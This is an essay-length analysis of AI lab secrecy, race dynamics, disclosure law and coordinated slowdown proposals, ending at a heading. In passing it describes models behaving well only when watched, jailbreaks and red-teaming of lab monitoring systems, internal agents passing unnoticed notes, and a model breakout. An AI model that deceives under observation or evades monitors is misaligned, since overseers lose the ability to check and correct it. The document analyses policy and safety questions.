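Outsiders can't compare MIRI's progress before and after 2018 because most of the later results are private. By 2022 Yudkowsky and Soares felt their alignment research had failed, and *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* announced a shift towards policy and public outreach. But they mainly thought the research was too slow for the time remaining, which could have been true with or without secrecy.

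### GPT-4 and two reasons for silence

OpenAI had already warned in its 2018 charter, as Axios noted, that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. For example, its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 contained many test results but left out the model's size, design, training data, training method and computing power. OpenAI cited both competition and the safety implications of large models, but didn't say which reason applied to which details.

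In an interview with The Verge that month, Sutskever said that competition was the more important reason at the time, but that he expected safety to become more important as models grew more powerful. So by his account, the company had begun keeping research secret mainly for commercial reasons, and earlier than the safety argument alone required.

Secrecy slows a careless rival whatever the company's motive, so a commercial motive doesn't make the safety argument wrong. But a company that mainly wants to protect its market has no particular reason to use the time it gains for safety work, and it may also keep a useful safety technique secret because customers would pay for it.

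### Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic gave the clearest recent version of the argument when it let METR investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

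ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a longer explanation from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work. He said the details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could also show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and called the decision a tradeoff.

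McCandlish said that it would be worse if everyone went faster. Unlike Yudkowsky, he didn't say that Anthropic needed a lead to be careful. His reason for secrecy would hold even if Anthropic were in last place, as long as it knew something the others didn't. It also doesn't depend on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals, because a general slowdown gives everybody more time.

The commercial reason was unusually strong that month, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Either reason would lead Anthropic to hide the same facts from the same companies, so the redactions alone can't show which mattered more. Anthropic's handling of information that has only safety value or only commercial value would reveal more. For instance, a company moved only by safety, unlike one moved only by profit, might share its methods with a careful competitor that was falling behind a careless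 one.

According to thezvi, Anthropic gave METR internal test scores, data on training and about 15 interviews with staff, although the interviews excluded some especially sensitive topics and the company withheld a few things altogether. For an earlier risk report, it had also given METR (2026) a version with five passages that are missing from the public one. A company can therefore keep information from competitors and still share it with outsiders who can keep it secret.

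### When secrecy lengthens a lead

Closure lengthens a project's lead only if it delays the rival by more than it delays the project. Suppose an open project would reach some capability in 24 months and its rival would reach it in 27:

| Policy | Project takes | Rival takes | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 24 months | 27 months | 3 months |
| Closed, with little lost help | 25 months | 32 months | 7 months |
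| Closed, with much lost help | 31 months | 32 months | 1 month |

In both closed cases, secrecy delays the rival by five months. In the last row, it also delays the project by seven months, because the project loses recruits, outside ideas and people who would have found its mistakes. The project's lead therefore shrinks.

The rival's delay depends on how long it needs to rediscover what the project is hiding. Yudkowsky complains that whenever somebody wants to keep an idea secret, a colleague says someone else is bound to publish something similar six months later. He considers this a poor excuse, partly because the delays can add up. Suppose a project has four secrets and a rival needs six months to rediscover each one. If the rival can work on all four at once, secrecy delays it by six months. If each discovery requires the one before, the delay is 24 months.

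Even six months would be a lot in 2026, about three times the gap between the leading US companies. But keeping a discovery secret helps very little if rivals are about to make it too, and companies two months apart are probably working on many of the same ideas.

Rivals may respond by keeping their research secret too. The leader then loses whatever it was learning from their papers, including which mistakes to avoid. A leader that is far ahead loses less, because it has less to learn from the others. When companies are nearly level, each could lose about as much as it gains, and all of them would go more slowly while none would gain a longer lead. McCandlish would presumably still count the slowdown as a benefit, but it wouldn't help someone who wants the careful project to get ahead.

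Secrecy also protects a careless leader, because it stops a more careful company from catching up. The people in this debate are all confident they know which rival is careless, but they disagree about which one it is. Hassabis thought OpenAI's openness was dangerous, while Musk and Altman had founded OpenAI partly because they didn't want AI to belong to a company like Google. An outsider who can't tell which project is more careful has no reason to hope that either one keeps its lead.

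### Spending the lead on safety

A longer lead makes a system safer only if the project uses it for safety. Suppose a company has a lead that would take six months to close at the ordinary pace of progress, and its rival is moving at twice that pace. The company can pause for three months before the rival catches up. If keeping its methods for speeding up research secret holds the rival to one and a half times the ordinary pace, the company can pause for four months. If its safety research runs at five times the ordinary speed, it can do as much in the extra month as it would ordinarily do in five. But if it spends that month training a stronger model, the secrecy leads to no additional safety research.

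Yudkowsky's other requirements are partly meant to prevent this. He wants the project's leaders to understand the danger, and its chief alignment expert to have almost unlimited influence over technical decisions. He also wants the leaders to accept that staff may prepare to erase the disks in case the board suddenly decides to publish the AI. A project that adopted his secrecy but not these other requirements would be harder to copy but still careless.

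Anthropic's case shows how hard this is to check from outside. KSL reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to slow AI's improvement so that safety measures could catch up. METR was investigating at the time, and later estimated that Anthropic's own models were improving about twice as fast as before. This doesn't prove that the company was neglecting safety, since it could have been doing more safety work as well, and McCandlish promised new safety and security measures in the following weeks. Records of how the company used its staff, chips and time could settle the question, but they would also help a competitor, so they are among the records it has the most reason to keep secret.

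METR's agreement with Anthropic offers a partial solution. Anthropic could remove evidence, but METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether any findings depended heavily on it. Reviewers with similar access could report how much of its lead a company was using for safety without revealing how it got that lead.

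## What secrecy costs in safety

Keeping research secret can give a project more time for safety work, but it can also make that work slower or worse. If secrecy adds four months to a project's lead, but the project then needs six extra months to find mistakes that outsiders would have pointed out, it would have done better to publish.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom weighed the two effects in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He uses "openness" mostly to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. He also considers a company's openness about its safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and reaches a different conclusion about each.

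### Why openness can help now and hurt later

Bostrom thinks almost any kind of openness is good in the short term. Software costs very little to copy, so publishing it lets more people benefit sooner. Over a somewhat longer period, the effect on progress is harder to predict. If a rule forced every company to publish, researchers would waste less time repeating one another's work, but companies might invest less because they would profit less from their discoveries. A lab that decides on its own to publish more probably speeds up progress, especially in basic theory. Bostrom expected faster progress at this stage to do more good than harm, with benefits such as economic growth and fewer road deaths.

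Bostrom's answer changes when he considers AI at least as capable as people. Openness would bring such AI sooner and leave less time to prepare. It would probably also speed up capability research more than safety research, because safety researchers are likely to publish most of their work anyway. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might still want to hurry, since almost 1% of them die each year and a superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Bostrom gives speed little weight either way, because he thinks a little more openness would change the pace only modestly.

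He worries more about how close the race would be. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the leader from the rest, so more developers stay near the front. If making an AI controllable takes six months of work after everything else is finished, a leader two months ahead can't do that work without losing its lead. It also can't accept a safety measure that makes its AI much slower. And with more competitors, it is more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

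This harm comes at the end of the race, whereas most of the benefits come earlier. Anything a lab publishes decades before the end would have spread by then anyway, so Bostrom suggests that a lab could start open and close later, much as Sutskever proposed at OpenAI. But he also notes that openness can reassure people that nobody will monopolise AI, and a lab that can close whenever it likes offers little such reassurance.

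Treating the final stage as distant was reasonable in 2017 but is less so now that AI does much of the work of building its successors. But the leading companies are already so close together that whichever is ahead has less of a lead to lose by publishing.

### Mistakes that outsiders could find

A secret project prevents outsiders from making its AI either safer or more capable, but Bostrom gives a reason to think that safety suffers more. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they get more objective feedback about capability. They find out that a model writes broken code as soon as they run the code, but a model that behaves well only when it thinks people are watching could pass every test they give it. People who didn't build the model have less motive to believe that it is safe.

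There is some evidence that outsiders find flaws that developers miss. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and contain its own AI agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave British and American government testers access to unreleased versions of their safety filters. The testers found weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's safeguards on many different requests), and the companies used the results to improve the filters.

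But none of these reviewers needed the companies to publish anything. This is the best reply to the objection, and it works well for flaws that a few skilled people can find in a few weeks.

Inviting a few outside reviewers works less well for flaws that are hard to spot. If each outside researcher independently has a 2% chance of noticing a certain mistake, five invited reviewers have about a 10% chance of finding it, while 200 readers of a published paper have about a 98% chance. The true difference is smaller because real readers share training and assumptions, so they tend to miss the same mistakes. But a company is also likely to invite reviewers who think somewhat as it does, and it may take someone who thinks differently to notice a mistake in the theory behind an alignment method.

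### Safety methods that stay inside one company

Leike argues in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that researchers should share progress on alignment freely rather than compete over it, because everyone benefits when AI is better aligned. A company that keeps a safety method secret forces its rivals to rediscover the method or do without it, and one of them may build advanced AI first.

Suppose a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to build a powerful system first. The careful company's system would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster and the careless company's would have a 40% chance, so the overall risk is 25%. The careful company has a method that could make its rival's system safer, but publishing it would also reveal something about capability and raise the rival's chance of finishing first to 60%.

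| The careful company's choice | Rival finishes first | Risk if the rival wins | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the method secret | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| Publishes, and it helps the rival a lot | 60% | 20% | 16% |
| Publishes, and it helps the rival a little | 60% | 35% | 25% |
| Publishes, and the rival ignores it | 60% | 40% | 28% |

In the second row, publishing would reduce the overall risk even if it guaranteed that the rival won, because a 20% risk is lower than 25%. In the last row, publishing only helps the rival. Whether to publish therefore depends mainly on whether a careless company would use the method. It probably would if the method added little time and didn't make the model worse, but probably not if the method required a year of testing, which is the kind of safety work that creates the need for a lead.

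### What rivals imagine

Race models don't clearly support the worry that a company that can't see what its rival is doing may assume the worst and cut more corners to keep up. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the danger was lowest when teams knew nothing about anyone's capability, and Bostrom cites this result as a reason for caution about revealing capabilities.

However, that result depends on teams not knowing their own capability either. Real companies constantly test their AI systems, so it is more realistic to compare teams that know only their own capability with teams that know everyone's. In the examples with two and five teams, knowing everyone's capability made disaster less likely or left the risk unchanged. The examples assume that capability and safety matter about equally to who wins. Under that assumption, hiding progress does not reduce the risk of disaster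 in the model.

Publishing some facts could still make a race worse. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company announces that it has moved a lot of computing power to internal research, its competitors may feel they have to do the same. The researchers would instead give such figures to regulators or to reviewers bound by confidentiality agreements.

Openness about goals, plans and governance is easier to defend. Bostrom thinks that it builds trust, and that companies have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed if they expect to benefit even when a rival wins. In the race model, this would reduce enmity, so a careful project would need a smaller lead. But this depends on rivals believing what a company publishes, and a company could publish admirable goals and pursue different ones.

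### Power without scrutiny

If a secret project succeeds, a few people could gain control of an extremely powerful technology before anyone else knows it exists. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) says the fear of concentrating this power is justified, because whoever builds AGI may also determine its values.

Whether openness would spread power more widely depends on what is scarce. In a closed world, each group has to find every important idea itself, which favours large groups. Bostrom illustrates this with a simple model. If each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year, a group of n researchers working for y years finds all k of the ideas it needs with probability

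(1 − e^(−rny))^k

If r is 0.01, a lone researcher has about a 10% chance of finding any given idea in ten years, and a team of ten has a 63% chance. If other people have published everything except the last idea, the team is between six and seven times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If both have to find three ideas, the team is about 290 times as likely to succeed.

Openness helps small groups when ideas are scarce, but chips are what's scarce now, so it helps whoever already owns a lot of them, mostly large companies and governments. Bostrom thinks openness would still make it less likely that one small group monopolises AI. He isn't sure this is an improvement, because a world with many powerful AIs could be very dangerous if attacking is easier than defending. The AIs also might not keep one another in check, and they might all have the same flaw if their developers had used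 the same published design.

The best reply to the worry about power is that outsiders can hold a company to account without seeing its code. They need to know what it plans to do, who makes the decisions and how well its safeguards work. A company can reveal these things while keeping its training methods secret.

But a company can easily withhold all of this and call it caution. When Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report in 2026, it gave both a safety reason and a commercial reason for the same redactions. The people involved may not know which reason motivated them. Bostrom remarks that most groups will probably consider themselves exceptionally altruistic and careful about safety, whether or not they are.

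### The case for open weights

Supporters of open-weight models think leaving AI to a few companies is the greater danger. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, quotes Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist. He argues that proprietary systems will soon control what everyone reads and watches, and that this threatens society far more in the short term than "any imagined catastrophe" from people misusing open-source AI. He considers the benefits of open platforms for progress, safety, economic development and cultural diversity "overwhelming". Another supporter complains that corporate lobbyists are telling politicians AI is dangerous enough to require licences for large models, and suspects that some of their employers just want to avoid open-source competition.

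LeCun is right to include safety among the benefits. Outsiders can prompt a closed model, but they usually can't retrain it or look inside it. Much of what researchers know about how safety training affects performance comes from experiments on open-weight models, including those by Huang, Sun and their colleagues. If every developer had kept its models private, only the developers could have done this work, and they would have had a commercial reason not to publish unflattering results.

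But nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, and anyone who downloads it can train away its safeguards. LeCun's comparison also depends on how bad the worst misuse or accident could be. He considers catastrophe imaginary, while Yudkowsky expects a stolen AGI to destroy the world, so they can agree on every benefit of openness and still disagree about releasing a very powerful model.

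Developers can compromise between secrecy and openness for less powerful models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers decide how openly to release each model by assessing its risks and showing that it is safe. It also finds that developers differ widely in their safety practices and have no common standard for making this decision. The best open-weight models are several months behind the best closed ones, so outside researchers can study fairly advanced systems even if the newest stay closed. Developers can also release a model's parameters without publishing how to train the next one, which reveals less to rivals than full openness would.

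### Powerful models inside companies

Companies usually run their most thorough safety tests just before they release a model to the public. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares this to crash-testing cars or checking toys for choking hazards. Testing just before release makes sense when the main risk is to the customer, but AI developers use their models internally long before customers get them.

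*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites Dario Amodei's statement that AI generated about 90% of Anthropic's internal code, and another that Claude was playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude". According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's staff reported being four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview, which the company used widely while the model was in the later stages of development. OpenAI's researchers used Codex, their coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of its new versions. A revised version of *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) adds that Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have used Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 internally before releasing them.

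Nearly all of this information comes from the companies, which choose what to reveal. Customers, journalists and outside researchers quickly learn a lot about a released model, but they learn about an internal one only if the company or a leaker tells them.

Internal models can also be more dangerous than the public versions. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" models, which don't refuse any request. An internal model may also have permission to read secret code, change experiments and start training runs. If it were misaligned, it could distort safety research, hide vulnerabilities in the company's software or corrupt the training data for its successor.

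People who argue for secrecy assume that a careful project will spend months making a powerful system safe to use. Secrecy would leave outsiders least able to check the project's work during those months, when they would have the most reason to. The project's own staff might also miss something important. For example, OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another notes for months before the company noticed.

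### Publishing safety methods but not capability methods

A careful project could compromise by publishing its safety research and keeping the rest secret. Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much about anything else.

That condition excludes a lot. Training on people's preferences made InstructGPT more truthful, but it also turned a language model that was awkward to use into a popular product. A method for adding safe behaviour without damaging a model's other skills might work equally well for adding programming skills. A tool that shows why a network made a mistake helps developers correct mathematical errors as well as bad motives. Details of a monitoring system may be useless for building a stronger AI, but a misaligned model that read them could learn what to avoid.

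What a rival could do with a piece of research therefore matters more than whether it is called safety research. A test for deception, a description of an accident or an argument that a popular alignment method will fail does little to help a rival build a more powerful system. A more efficient training method helps a lot, even if a safety team invented it.

For research that falls in between, a company could publish after a delay. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies first share some facts, such as which models belong to the same family, only with auditors and regulators, and publish them later. When the leading companies are about two months apart, a secret loses much of its competitive value within half a year. But half a year may be too long if a rival is about to make a mistake that the research would prevent. The company could then share the method privately with that rival,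 although it would have to trust the rival not to use it mainly to go faster.

### Giving reviewers private access

Charnock and colleagues list questions that a company should answer about its internal models, including how long the models work without a person steering them, what share of changes to the company's training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tried to make a model fool its monitors. They suggest publishing general answers and giving sensitive details to trusted reviewers. The public might learn that a company uses AI to generate training data, while reviewers learn exactly where in the process it does so. The company would also publish test scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

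This would meet most of the objections to secrecy without revealing much, but the reviewers would have little power if the company could choose them, limit what they see and end the arrangement. Kwon and Casper describe stronger systems in other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants with immediate access to monitoring data, and drug companies have to give regulators detailed plans for trials before starting them. An inspector based at an AI company could check claims that a visiting reviewer has to take on trust. But more people would then know the company's secrets, so the inspectors would need good security too.

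### What California's law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025. Its strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). They must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model they deploy.

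The law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a model that stays inside the company needs no public report. The company must still send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets. The office must keep these summaries confidential.

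An earlier version of California's *SB 53* would have required independent audits from 2030 and public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill (2025). To satisfy opponents, legislators removed both requirements and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Kwon and Casper object that the state now receives summaries without the underlying test data and has no independent way to check them.

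Companies can redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without revealing what they are protecting, and they must keep the unredacted text for five years. This makes it a little harder to pass off a commercial secret as a safety measure, because an investigator who later obtained the unredacted text could compare it with the stated reason.

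The rules on incidents leave out some of the events that matter most to the case for secrecy. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But the theft of a model's parameters counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a thief could copy a powerful model and wipe out its developer's lead without the developer having to report it. A breakout like the one at OpenAI in July 2026 would count only if it hurt someone, caused catastrophic harm, or involved a model deceiving its developer in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

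Other companies may also learn about incidents too late to benefit. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report that combines and anonymises the details of the incidents it has reviewed. A company that wanted to avoid a rival's mistake would need more detailed information sooner.

### What the EU code adds

The European Union's code of practice lets companies voluntarily show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its signatories, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and DeepSeek aren't on the list, though the Act can still apply to them. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the Commission could begin enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models on 2 August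 2026.

The code goes further than California's law in some ways. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers models that companies are developing or using as well as those they sell. It also requires companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached. That estimate would be valuable to a rival, but it goes to the EU's AI Office, which must respect commercial confidentiality. Charnock and colleagues note that a company's report on a model must also describe how the company uses it to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But Kwon and Casper point out that the detailed report is due only when the model goes on the market. Until then, the authorities mainly have the company's general framework.

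Companies also have to report more about serious incidents. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), they must report within two to 15 days, depending on severity, and include the chain of events, the model's part in them and the root cause. They must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the problem, and a final report within 60 days after that. These details could help another developer avoid the same failure, if the AI Office found a way to pass them on without revealing trade secrets.

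Both systems leave companies a lot of discretion. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with both. The framework covers internal models only "in some cases", when there is a risk that those models will get around oversight, and says that OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for advice. A careful company could tell regulators and reviewers much more without publishing its code or training methods, and would therefore keep the part of its lead that secrecy protects.

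## Gaining time by agreement instead of a lead

If every serious developer agrees to do the same safety work, none of them falls behind the others by doing it. A careful project then only has to stay ahead of developers outside the agreement.

Suppose company A could finish a powerful but unsafe system today. B is two months behind, C is four months behind and D is nine months behind. Any company outside an agreement may skip the safety work, so A's time depends on who joins:

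| Companies in the agreement | Nearest company outside it | Time A has for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| None | B | 2 months |
| A and B | C | 4 months |
| A, B and C | D | 9 months |

If the safety work takes eight months, an agreement between A, B and C is enough, and A finishes a month before D. If it takes 12 months, D finishes first. But A, B and C could also share the work. If six of the 12 months of work can't be divided and the three companies split the rest equally, the work takes eight months.

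A single refusal can undo most of this gain. If B stays out, A is back to two months, even if C and D both sign. D may also speed up, and if it doubles its pace, it closes a nine-month gap in four and a half months. But a follower that progresses mainly by copying the leaders will slow down when they do.

The leading US companies are about two months apart, and China lagged the US by an average of about seven months up to the end of 2025. An agreement among those companies might therefore increase the time for safety work from about two months to about seven. Gaining the year or two that Yudkowsky wanted would require China to join the agreement or fall further behind, and Greenblatt's plans for gaining that much time rely on governments.

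### The Pacing the Frontier letter

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that the top AI companies find a coordinated way to pause development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Days later, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could slow development when needed (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). In July, Altman suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency as one model for such a body, but left open how it would enforce its rules (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

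On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces in full. They warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capability could then grow too fast for people to understand or control. They say society may need more time, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore ask the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

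The signatories thus accept much of Yudkowsky's argument. They agree that safety may need more time and that any developer who takes that time puts itself at a competitive disadvantage. But they want to gain the time by agreement instead of by building a lead over competitors.

The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind. In an early count that thezvi quotes, 546 signatories came from Anthropic (about 10% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 from Google (about 2%). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI was absent. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman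 said OpenAI had helped with its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, says in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* that he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a pace still much faster than today's. Soares thought the letter was too soft and suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models breaking out of test environments, while signatories meant AI replacing humanity. The vague wording probably helped attract signatures, but it postponed the argument about how much to slow down.

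### Rivals agree in public

In early September, Pachocki went further and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, also asked for mandatory national requirements and promised to keep supporting state laws until Congress acted. That week, Altman told staff that OpenAI could coordinate a voluntary slowdown with other companies, but that some might refuse, according to Siddiqui.

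On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. The four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei thought an additional year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*). Yudkowsky had asked for about as much time in 2017, but Amodei hoped to get it by slowing the whole industry.

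The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes his plan. Outside evaluators would get offices, badges and laptops inside each company. Companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from democratic governments. Governments would then seek agreements with their adversaries, starting with a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

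Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. He welcomed a federal framework but said companies didn't need to wait for one. Later that month, OpenAI unilaterally paused its most advanced training.

The private talks were less ambitious than the public statements. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that the three companies had been talking for several weeks, apparently about cooperating on safety and not about slowing or halting development. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that they were also working on an industry standards body. Altman told staff that the companies would have to create one without relying on the US government to lead.

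### Antitrust law and the first answers from governments

Competitors who agree to slow their products' improvement risk breaking antitrust law, which exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to compete less. On 18 September, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs object only to rivals agreeing to slow down together, not to a company slowing down by itself. On their reading, a careful company may slow down alone and lose its position, but it may not protect that position by getting its rivals to agree to slow down too.

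Amodei had asked the government to permit talks between the companies, but OpenAI thought its safety discussions needed no waiver. A bill in Congress would let companies share information about threats such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Asianet Newsable describes the exemption as one for sharing information, so it might not cover a joint limit on progress. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst quoted by thezvi, proposed a broader arrangement with a protocol for coordinated delays.

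The Trump administration's first response was hostile. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Chinese state media also criticised the plan, especially because Amodei's essay talked about slowing China's progress and widening the US lead. *China Daily* objected that a framework without China would not be global.

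There were also reasons to doubt the companies. Axios quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. A company could sincerely want its rivals to slow down and still oppose a rule that would constrain it.

### Would a company pause alone?

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original version of Anthropic's scaling policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. According to Semafor, one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

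The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The developer that paused also loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems. The policy now makes commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
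|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
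| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" means roughly that AI can replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or that it has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. METR's central estimate of Anthropic's acceleration in October was already about twofold.

When companies are two months apart, Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence of a safe lead, and the second commitment no longer applies if even one rival is careless. Anthropic therefore promises a delay mainly when competition is weak or everyone is careful. In a close race with a careless rival, which is the dangerous case, it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

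OpenAI and Meta made firmer promises. In an August letter that thezvi reproduces, Senator Bernie Sanders reminded both companies that they had said in 2025 they would stop development if a model reached a critical level of risk without adequate safeguards. He wanted them to stop development immediately.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, whom thezvi also quotes, argues that when one company stops, it becomes easier for others to stop, and that this can justify stopping alone if the danger is great enough. No company has tested this by giving up its position for long. OpenAI's pauses lasted weeks, and its rivals didn't stop all work in response.

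### Carlsmith's analysis of restraint

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, examined these choices in a 2026 essay on "capability restraint". He distinguishes individual restraint, which one developer can exercise alone, from collective restraint, in which several developers slow down because of an agreement, a regulator or pressure from one another.

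A developer acting alone can show restraint in two main ways. It can burn a lead, using its advantage to slow down without falling behind, or it can drop out of the race and let others pass. Burning a lead gains no more time than the length of the lead, and everyone may race harder to get one. A developer that drops out can still publish safety research, but the remaining companies are as dangerous as before.

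Carlsmith thinks AI development may be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma. Collective restraint looks hopeless in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

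Suppose the country values a safe future under its own leadership at 1, a safe future under its rival's at v, and one that follows mutual restraint at the average of the two. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 0.5 and restraint is worth

0.9 × (1 + v)/2

If the rival has stopped, restraint is therefore better whenever v is above one-ninth. A country would race only if it found its rival's leadership almost as bad as extinction. But if the rival races, holding back is worth only 0.4v, and the country races too. So a government that announces that its rival will never cooperate makes cooperation less likely.

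The example assumes that both sides believe the risks are real. Carlsmith acknowledges that a country or company that thinks extinction is impossible may race no matter what others do, and may not want a mutual slowdown.

### Deciding what to limit

An agreement has to define what its members will limit. A cap on the computing power for a single training run is easy to state, but a company could get around it by splitting its work into many smaller experiments. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof therefore proposes capping all the computing power a company uses for research and development, with a rising tax below the cap and a separate limit on individual training runs as a backstop.

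Forethought would target AI more narrowly, focusing on systems that can do AI research because they could make progress explosive, and would encourage the most helpful uses. This would give up fewer benefits, but the same coding skills can improve a hospital's software and the code used to train AI. A rule that separates these uses has to cover how companies use their models internally, which is harder to observe than how many chips they own.

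Governments could instead require every company to spend a minimum share of its compute on safety. Companies would then have a reason to relabel capability research as safety research. thezvi prefers requiring companies to make a safety case before they continue development, but considers this harder to implement.

The same rules can also delay some companies more than others. If one company's design is easy to inspect and another's isn't, the first might need three months to meet a standard of evidence and the second eight. This would reward the safer design, but it would also give the second company a strong reason to oppose the standard.

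Carlsmith thinks an agreement to pause AI development should also allow safety research and harmless uses to continue, and should include a way to approve the next stage of development once it is safe enough. He expects the standards to need repeated judgement as AI advances, because one pause won't solve the problem for good.

### Checking compliance and punishing cheats

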